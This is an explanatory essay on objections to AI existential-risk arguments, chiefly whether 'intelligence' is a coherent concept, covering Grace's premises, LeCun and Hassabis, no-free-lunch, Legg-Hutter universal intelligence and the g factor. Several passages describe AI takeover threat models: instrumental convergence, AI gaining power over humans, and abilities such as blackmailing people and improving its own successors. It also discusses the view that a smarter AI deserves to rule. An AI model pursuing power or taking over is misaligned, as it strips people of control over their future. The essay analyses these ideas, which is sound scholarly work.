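# Three common objections to AI risk arguments: that intelligence is not real, that a smarter AI has a right to rule, and that concern signals a cult

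## What is the case for AI risk, and what does each objection deny?

The case for AI risk is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people could take control of the future from humanity or cause its extinction. Philosophers, computer scientists and staff at leading AI companies have defended versions of this argument. Many people find it absurd when they first hear it, and they tend to raise one of three objections. Some say that intelligence isn't real, so it would be meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans". Others say that a machine with a better mind than ours would deserve to be in charge. Still others say that the people raising the alarm are a cult or have a business interest in raising it.

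People who suspect a cult usually have two overlapping groups in mind. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Its members developed many of the AI risk arguments before universities took much interest. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see AI risk as one of the most important problems to work on, and donors from the movement have paid for much of the research.

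### The argument, premise by premise

People state the case at very different lengths. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, need only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A fuller version comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where she sets the argument out in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future.) In ordinary words, and with one assumption pulled into the open that Grace leaves inside another, it goes like this:

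1. People will build AI systems more capable than any human.
2. At least some of those systems will pursue goals.
3. Capability brings power, in the end enough power to overrule humans.
4. The systems' goals may conflict with human goals.
5. A future under the control of such systems would be a very bad one.

The first four premises together give the conclusion that humans could lose control of the future. The fifth makes that loss a catastrophe.

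Grace's post asks what follows if people build such systems, without defending the claim that they will. In her slides for *Will AI end everything?*, however, the first step of the argument is the unqualified claim that there will be very smart AI. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The campaign group PauseAI sets a higher bar in its own five-step version, which is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A critic who finds godlike machines implausible therefore still needs an argument against slightly superhuman ones.

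Grace gives three reasons why a machine would have goals. First, a system that accepts an objective and works out the steps itself saves its owner labour, so companies will pay for one. Second, training may produce goal-seeking systems even when nobody intended it. Third, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences may have some reason to make them consistent, and so to drift towards a single aim.

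She then doubts that these pressures produce the dangerous kind of goal. Her scale runs from a thermostat to a utility maximiser, a system that always picks whatever scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes, given what it believes. A household robot could keep the house tidy using a huge list of reflexes, each tying one situation to one movement, without looking for strange new ways to get houses tidy. Grace thought buyers might well prefer tame systems like that, and she described a future in which demand stayed mostly with programs like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. The market has instead moved toward agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, though this doesn't settle whether those agents are anything like maximisers.

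The premise about conflict relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because those help with almost any goal. Grace gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it. An AI system could come into conflict with humanity in the same way, without any ill will.

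Grace's objection to this idea concerns the size of the incentive. She writes that she would like some good romance and that controlling the universe would help, but gaining control would be so hard that she spends her time on other things. Whether seizing power is the best move for an AI system depends on how much easier it would be for the system than for her, and nobody knows how much. She is also unsure that a small error in a system's goals would be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had argued that human values are fragile. If boredom were left out, the "best" future might be one perfect moment on repeat. Grace points out that a face without a nose looks wrong too, yet image generators that learn from many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

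She considers two routes to power for AI, a fast one in which superhuman AI destroys humanity outright and a slow one in which it gathers resources until humans no longer decide much. She questions both, largely because human power seems to rest more on shared knowledge and social position than on individual brains.

In one test of the whole argument, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout, and most of it still reads well. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's and can do things no individual can, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. The argument must therefore depend on some difference between AI systems and corporations, which its defenders need to specify. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A wiki page from AI Impacts, the research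 group where she works, gives a similar assessment, that each premise has a substantial probability and so the conclusion has one too large to neglect. This is a weaker claim than some campaigners make, and it is the one an objection must refute.

The value judgement in the fifth premise is easy to miss. Grace includes it in her claim that the outcomes AI systems aim for would be about as bad as an empty universe "by human lights". PauseAI states it as a separate step, that a takeover is "probably bad for most humans".

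Refuting all five premises would still leave other arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists a version of the five-premise argument first, then nine others. One is that AI, even without goals of its own, could speed up the development of other catastrophic technologies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which AI-driven damage to economies and political systems builds up until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

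### Where the three objections land

Most critics dispute the middle steps of the case. Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity might survive by which of their two premises fails. Technical progress might stall, societies might stop the research, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might catch and disable the dangerous ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs another common objection, that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, so people should work on that frailty and devote few resources to takeover scenarios. These objections are more conventional than the three everyday ones because they are claims about how machines, people and institutions will behave, which evidence can support or undermine.

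Someone who says that intelligence isn't real is questioning whether the first premise means anything. If "more capable than any human" has no meaning, the premise is neither true nor false and the argument can't begin. A benchmark score doesn't answer this objection, because the critic will ask what the benchmark measures. A defender has to state the premise without the disputed word, then give some reason to think that what it describes comes in degrees. AI Impacts offers one candidate wording on its wiki, which describes systems "more capable than a human at many economically valuable tasks, including strategic decision making". Grace concedes that "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" are vague. She guesses that further work would clarify these terms without defeating the argument.

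Someone who thinks a smarter AI should rule can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, agreeing that the outcome would be bad by human standards but denying that human standards should decide the matter. Evidence about machines can't answer this objection and may strengthen it, because someone who believes the better mind should be in charge will see each new demonstration that AI systems outperform people as another reason to hand over control. The reply has to come from moral and political philosophy. It must address both the claim that superior judgement gives a right to command and the separate claim, known as successionism, that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Neither claim is consistent with the view that intelligence is unreal, because if "smarter" means nothing, being smarter can't entitle a machine to anything.

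Calling the people who worry about AI a cult denies none of the five premises, which could all be true even if everyone who ever asserted them belonged to one. But few people can check the premises for themselves, and they are persuaded partly by the fact that informed people are worried. The last of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists appeals to the opinions of AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists, whose median members often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at about 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts itself warns that, to its knowledge, none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A critic who could show that a closed movement had shaped the specialists' opinions would weaken that argument further, but would not affect the argument about capable machines with conflicting goals. A proper reply therefore needs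 to establish what the movement is actually like and when facts of that sort should change anyone's mind.

People mix these objections together in conversation, and the wording can mislead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, dismisses AI risk in religious terms, but he is objecting to the forecasts rather than to the people who believe them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his position into numbered premises, in which the charge of "unfalsifiable religious speculation" rests on the claims that the forecasts make no testable predictions and that they contradict themselves by describing machines able to destroy the world yet limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail them. Both complaints would apply equally to a forecast from someone who belonged to no movement, so they call for an answer based on evidence.

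### How earlier classifications sort them

Several writers have classified objections to AI risk, and they disagree about where these three belong. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, uses six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. "Let the Smarter Beings Win" is listed under ethics. Yampolskiy replies that most of humanity does not agree, "perhaps because of a strong inherent pro-human bias". This partly concedes the objection, because a bias does not justify humanity's position. Yampolskiy does not answer the claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that risk researchers are crazy, and only lists them for possible later work.

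*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the longer follow-up, groups objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". It puts doubts about defining intelligence under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", and gives the reasonable answer that even if intelligence is only a messy bundle of task-specific tricks, a machine that had mastered them would be dangerous. Its answer on succession is weaker. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that people who want AI to replace humanity should still want safety work, because a careless handover could ruin the plan. That is true, but it doesn't address the claim that replacement would be good. They discuss the cult charge under "Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias", and reply that organisations out for money would be unlikely to choose such an obscure subject. This answers an accusation of greed, but working on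 an obscure subject is no evidence that a group isn't a cult.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong post, sorts objectors by the step of the argument they reject. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence isn't coming, "How-skeptics" that it couldn't take over, "Why-skeptics" that it wouldn't try, and "Solvabilists" that people will fix the danger in time. "Anthropociders" think an AI takeover would be good, and they include anyone who holds that AI deserves to win. Putting them in their own class separates the moral dispute from the factual ones more cleanly than either survey does. The post places the other two objections under Fizzlers. That seems right for the claim that intelligence isn't a coherent concept. It is an odder fit for suspicion of the people involved, because someone who distrusts the forecasters has as much reason to doubt their claims about an AI system's goals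 as their claims about its arrival.

The two surveys also assume that scepticism is an error to cure, which the LessWrong post mostly avoids doing. Yampolskiy likens it to climate denial, prescribes education, and doubts that a sharp mind could study the best AI risk literature and "remain unconvinced". The 2021 paper does welcome healthy scepticism, reserves the word "denial" mainly for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and discloses that its author would gain from a thriving safety field. But classifying objections by type of mistake assumes that each one is mistaken. Grace doesn't fit that approach well. She works on AI risk and drew her outline from many conversations with people who worry about it, and she still found more than a dozen gaps and counterarguments.

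## Does the case need a definition of intelligence?

People who say that intelligence isn't real mean different things. Some mean that it is an artefact of IQ testing. Others mean that machines only imitate it, that no mind has the general kind, or that nobody can agree on what the word means. A person can hold one of these views and reject another. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award (computing's most prestigious prize) and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, says that general intelligence doesn't exist. He also thinks machines can reach human level, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. The first premise of the AI risk case is that people will build AI systems more capable than any human, and the question is whether any of these views would make that premise meaningless.

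### IQ tests

Critics who call intelligence a social construct usually have IQ tests in mind, and people did construct those. The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to assess children with learning problems, using 30 short everyday tasks such as counting coins and naming parts of the body. Later psychologists chose other tasks and weighted them differently. Legg and Hutter (2007) review this history in *Universal Intelligence* before proposing their own definition. They accept that cultures emphasise different abilities, which may make a truly objective comparison between people impossible. They also report that scores are stable over time and predict academic performance, and that most psychologists think the tests reliably measure something important. Experts disagree about whether the tests measure intelligence itself or only part of it.

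IQ is the wrong measure for machines. A score gives a person's position within a human population whose average is set at 100. On the usual American scale, an IQ of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average, which is meaningless because no person comes anywhere near it. Legg and Hutter also point out that a machine could earn a respectable IQ by combining separate programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on, yet be nearly useless at everything else.

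Critics are therefore right to be unimpressed by the claim that some future AI will have an IQ of 1,000, but the first premise doesn't mention IQ. An AI system that could plan and engineer better than every human organisation would be just as dangerous if IQ tests had never been invented. Psychologists have also found that people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others, a pattern they summarise as the g factor, but this finding is about how abilities are related, not whether they exist.

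### Imitation

The complaint that machines only imitate intelligence can be philosophical or practical. In the philosophical version, Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Both thought experiments are meant to show that intelligent behaviour can occur without real intelligence.

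Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how a system works, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. This doesn't address whether a machine has a mind or whether its interests matter morally, but the first four premises of the AI risk case depend on neither. A machine with no understanding would still drive its human rivals out of business if it ran a company better than they did.

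On the practical reading, a copy can't surpass the original and will fail wherever there is nothing to copy. LeCun holds something close to this view about language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In 2026 he suggested that they aren't intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, which is different from having stored knowledge or learned skill. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* includes his remark alongside the views of two researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

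Some predictions that follow from this reading have failed. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from a vast number of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, with no human moves to imitate, and became far better than any human within three days. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Still, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a critic can fairly doubt that the result applies to systems that learn from human writing.

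Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, took a middle position in the same 2026 exchange. He said that current models were strong at code and mathematics, that their reasoning was becoming more general, and that seven years earlier he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many rival definitions. He thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The remark about breakthroughs was soon out of date, because by the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. The systems drew on techniques from human papers, as mathematicians do, but they couldn't have copied the proofs, because nobody had written them before.

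In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check whether an answer is right. Someone who shares LeCun's view can still argue that machines will struggle where no such check exists. That is a reasonable doubt about how far current methods will go, but it is no longer a reason to think that AI systems can only rearrange human work.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the argument that followed. LeCun argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised, and we feel general only because we can't perceive the problems we can't think about. Chess was one of his examples. He said "we suck at it" because good play requires searching through huge numbers of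 possible moves, and human memory is too small for that.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but his claim was about what a system could learn in principle. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Hassabis holds that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

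LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment, with general intelligence, which in Hassabis's sense means being able to adapt to any computable task. They think humans have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they call far from obvious, a person has finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

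Each side has chosen a standard that makes its conclusion easy to reach. If "general" means good at every computable problem, nothing is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from a mouse or a mouse from a stone. If it means able to learn anything given unlimited time and memory, even a cheap home computer would qualify if it ran a program that tried every possible answer in turn. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is more useful than his appeal to Turing machines, because it concerns breadth that people have shown. Arguments about AI risk use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, which is also a matter of degree.

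LeCun's view also weakens the AI risk case less than his language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do useful things humans can't. Anyone who expects such a system has accepted the first premise in different words. Their chess example supports that premise too. They write that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, since ordinary computers play far better. If so, human performance isn't a natural limit. LeCun's lack of worry comes instead from a claim about an AI system's goals, that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are two separate things.

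Specialisation could still weaken the case somewhat. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that scarce resources and competition favour specialists, both in markets and in nature. If they are right, the most capable AI systems might be a protein designer, a programmer and a trader, each with little skill outside its own work. Many takeover stories instead feature a single system that is better than humans at nearly everything. But Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would include strategy and persuasion, because both are important human tasks. An owner could also have one system direct the specialists.

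### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's side also has a mathematical argument. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that every problem-solving method performs equally well, and so no better than chance, when averaged over all possible problems. François Chollet, creator of the widely used AI software library Keras, cited it in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He wrote that the theorem establishes "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied to that essay on the MIRI page that includes the AlphaGo Zero story.

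Three coin flips can show how the theorem works. Suppose that all eight possible sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, and the first two flips come up heads. Two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails. A forecaster will be right half the time whether they bet that the run will continue, bet that it will end, or guess at random. Even after a thousand heads in a row, tails is as likely as heads on the next flip, because when every sequence is equally likely, past flips carry no information about future ones.

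Yudkowsky replies that nobody lives in a world like that. In ours, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is probably biased, and a forecaster who learns from the past will beat one who doesn't. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). That is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails.

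Forecasting methods can then be more or less general. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. On a fair coin, for example, its forecasts soon settle near one half, so it loses little accuracy. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip, while Laplace's rule keeps giving heads a probability of about one third. This ranking holds for the kinds of patterns the real world tends to produce, and the case for AI risk doesn't need it to hold more widely.

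Chollet also argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answers that the human problem is much broader, since people have walked on the Moon and no octopus has. People still depended on the Moon being like the Earth in some ways, such as that reasoning from past experience works there. Humans would be helpless in a universe where it didn't.

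The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so if it ruled out machines more capable than humans, it would also rule out humans more capable than a random guesser. Replying to a critic who had used the theorem against them, Legg and Hutter point out that it assumes all problems count equally, an assumption their measure doesn't make.

The objection is partly right. A learner succeeds only because its built-in assumptions suit its surroundings, as Hassabis accepts, so no system can be good at literally everything. Goldfeder and colleagues try to draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem by restating it in terms of energy. They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist will outperform it. But this assumes that each task needs a separate share. When tasks have structure in common, effort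 on one helps with others, as learning to read helps with both law and medicine. How far that happens is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

### A definition, and a hidden choice inside it

The remaining complaint is that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski calls this "The Argument From Wooly Definitions" in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to programmers posted on his website, Idle Words. He observed that, depending on who is speaking, "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, fluency in language or accurate prediction. If we can define it only by pointing to ourselves, he said, we don't know that it is a quantity anyone can maximise. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might be crippled by despair or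 spend all its time in contemplation.

Ten years later, the definitions still haven't converged. Goldfeder and colleagues list seven prominent ones and find a fault in each. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues judge this definition impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would never stop growing.

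One way to answer Cegłowski is to supply a definition precise enough to calculate with. Legg and Hutter collected many informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

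The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. The formula uses only its behaviour, meaning how it chooses each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a job. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
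- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
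- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score, its "universal intelligence".

One of their examples of an environment is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count most. The measure also gives sensible rankings in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because it can only play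 chess. A basic program that records which actions have worked gets a higher score.

The weights are also the weak point. For example, three environments with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the first and poorly in the others, while agent B performs more evenly across all three.

| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
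|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4375 |

With the original weights, A's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, so A is the more intelligent agent. Reversing the weights makes B the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

A different reference machine can cause this sort of reversal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The rules of chess take many lines in an ordinary programming language, but in a language with a built-in command for chess they take one word, and chess becomes a "simple" environment with a large weight. Mathematicians often ignore this problem because switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Here, however, the complexity is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

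Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. But eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing at all, there is a reference machine that gives it very nearly the top score. The construction puts most of the weight on a world that gives normal rewards as long as the agent follows the chosen behaviour, and zero reward forever after the first deviation. They used a similar method to push AIXI, the idealised agent that is supposed to have the maximum score, close to the bottom. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

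Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in these proofs unnatural, and their theorems don't show that two sensible choices of machine would rank a human and a mouse differently. But we lack a principled way to exclude the unnatural machines. The best-known attempt to single out a natural one failed, and requiring the machine to be simple relative to some other machine only shifts the choice to that other machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. In addition, no program can calculate K exactly, so any real test must approximate it.

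Legg and Hutter have therefore shown that intelligence can be defined clearly, but not that there is one correct scale for it. Their definition does not resolve Cegłowski's doubt about whether intelligence is a single quantity.

However, the first premise may not need a single scale. If the table included an agent C that scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.5, C would beat both A and B in every environment, so it would come out ahead under any positive weights. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another across all computable environments, because for any agent some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. But one agent can beat another at every task on a short list of real-world tasks. "More capable than any human" then means better than the best human at each task on the list, and nobody has to agree on how to combine the tasks into one number.

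### The case without the word

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017) recommends roughly this approach. Its author, Matthew Graves, then a new MIRI staff writer (*February 2017 Newsletter*, 2017), separates vague words from ambiguous ones. An argument fails if a key word changes meaning between steps, but it can survive a vague word that keeps the same meaning throughout. Graves admits that the best arguments for AI risk use vague terms, but he doesn't think they are ambiguous, and he finds that the debate hardly changes when people replace "general intelligence" with a paraphrase.

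In his own paraphrase, some problem-solving abilities are much more general than others. Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. None of these existed while the human brain was evolving, so the brain can't contain a separate part for each. Whatever makes people good at building them must have evolved for other purposes. It is also useful for planning and invention, which help win conflicts.

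At the end of the MIRI reply, Graves lists five propositions and says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them:

1. A system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. Computational ability helps a system improve itself, and the resulting feedback loop could double its ability in weeks rather than years.
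4. Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that pursue whatever objective they are given.
5. Empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem-solver without them.

The word "intelligence" doesn't appear in the list, and a critic can dispute each item without first defining it. But "computational ability" has largely taken its place, and the last item still includes the word "general". Someone who doubts that mental ability is a single quantity will have the same doubt about computational ability, unless it means something as simple as processing speed. In that case, the second proposition is much less obvious, because most of the world's fast computers have no power over anybody.

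A more thorough rewrite would name the abilities by which people gain and keep power. Graves mentions most of them elsewhere in his reply. Drawing on his examples, the first premise becomes a claim that people will build AI systems better than the best humans at:

- scientific research and the design of new technology
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- making money, and using it to buy labour and computing power
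- persuading, hiring or blackmailing people
- planning against opponents who are making plans of their own
- improving AI systems, including their own successors.

Readers can understand this list without a theory of intelligence, because people already compete at everything on it and some do better than others. A critic who thinks intelligence is a myth can't dismiss the list on those grounds, and has to say which of the six abilities machines will fail to acquire. The list also makes Cegłowski's idea of a trade-off testable, because researchers can check whether systems that improve at science get worse at persuasion. It helps with LeCun's objection too, since it doesn't require any machine to be good at everything.

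Defenders of the rewritten argument must forecast six things instead of one. The word "intelligence" made it easy to treat progress in any area as progress towards a machine that could do all of them. Without that word, a proof of a hard theorem is direct evidence only about mathematics. It is indirect evidence about research in general, and even weaker evidence about winning over a hostile committee, where feedback is slow and nobody can check the answer by computer.

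Suppose each of the six abilities has an 80% chance of passing the best humans by some date. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If they always arrive together, it is 80%. A takeover might not need all six, since a system with enough money could hire people to supply some of what it lacked, and that would raise the lower figure. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the abilities tend to improve together, and why, and defining intelligence would not settle that.

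## Do abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems?

Calling one mind smarter than another makes most sense when the first is better at nearly everything. If each is better at half the tasks, which one is smarter depends on which tasks matter more. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Biologists have looked for the same pattern in animals, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models.

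### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, but explained why he doubts the danger in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Among other reasons, he thinks people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.

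Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He thinks his argument needs nothing more complicated. He also recalls a debate in 2022, when language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get them right, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do them, and Alexander writes that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

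Alexander's first step is hard to dispute. GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at practically every task people give them, so we can rank them without deciding how much each task counts. Extending the comparison to humans is harder, because people still beat the best models at some tasks and do much worse at others. We can't tell from the progress between GPT models when, or in what order, people will lose their remaining advantages.

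Pinker held to his position in a much longer reply that November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a fictional Rand gives Pinker a point for treating intelligence as "a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

Unlike people who call intelligence a myth, Pinker takes IQ seriously. He defends the g factor, which psychologists use to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests rise together. In 2022 the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why something that measures a real difference between people shouldn't extend beyond the human range. In a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Pinker answered that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He wrote that it describes differences among humans and reveals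 very little about how thinking works.

He compared g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine will probably have a better sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending the rating upwards. He added that if superintelligence means enormous IQ scores, it has existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

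Aaronson replied that we could recognise a superintelligence if we met one. It might exceed the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as he exceeded an average person. Whether anyone can build one is a separate question, but Aaronson saw no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit for intelligence, since the width of the birth canal and the energy supply restricted their size.

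### How psychologists find a general factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. To see how a general factor comes out of correlations, suppose many people take four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6.

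1. The psychologist rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The four tests then have a total variance of 4.
2. She looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. To stop her from inflating the sum with huge weights, the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 1/2.
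3. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue. Each test contributes its own variance of 1 plus 0.6 for each of the other three, which gives 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8.
4. Dividing by the total gives 2.8 / 4, so the first factor carries 70% of the variance.

If the tests had nothing to do with one another, no weighted sum would carry more than 25%. (Strictly, this method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis also sets aside the part of each test's variance that it shares with no other test, but the two methods often give similar pictures.)

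*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance on real tests. Psychologists have found the pattern in many populations, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. It also depends little on the choice of tests. When psychologists extracted g from separately designed sets of tests, the results correlated at more than 0.95, which is evidence against the view that IQ tests measure only the habits of their inventors.

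However, the arithmetic does not prove that a single general ability causes all the scores, as Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, pointed out in 1916. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities and that each test draws on 600 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 360 abilities, which gives a correlation of 360 / 600, or 0.6. Thomson's model therefore produces the same correlations as before, with the same first factor at 70%, although it contains no general ability. Other theories explain the correlations by supposing that growth in one ability during childhood promotes growth in others.

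The biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reification, meaning that they had turned a mathematical summary into a thing in the head. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he listed quantities that had all risen over ten years, including his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle. These quantities would correlate strongly and yield a large first principal component, but that component would mean nothing.

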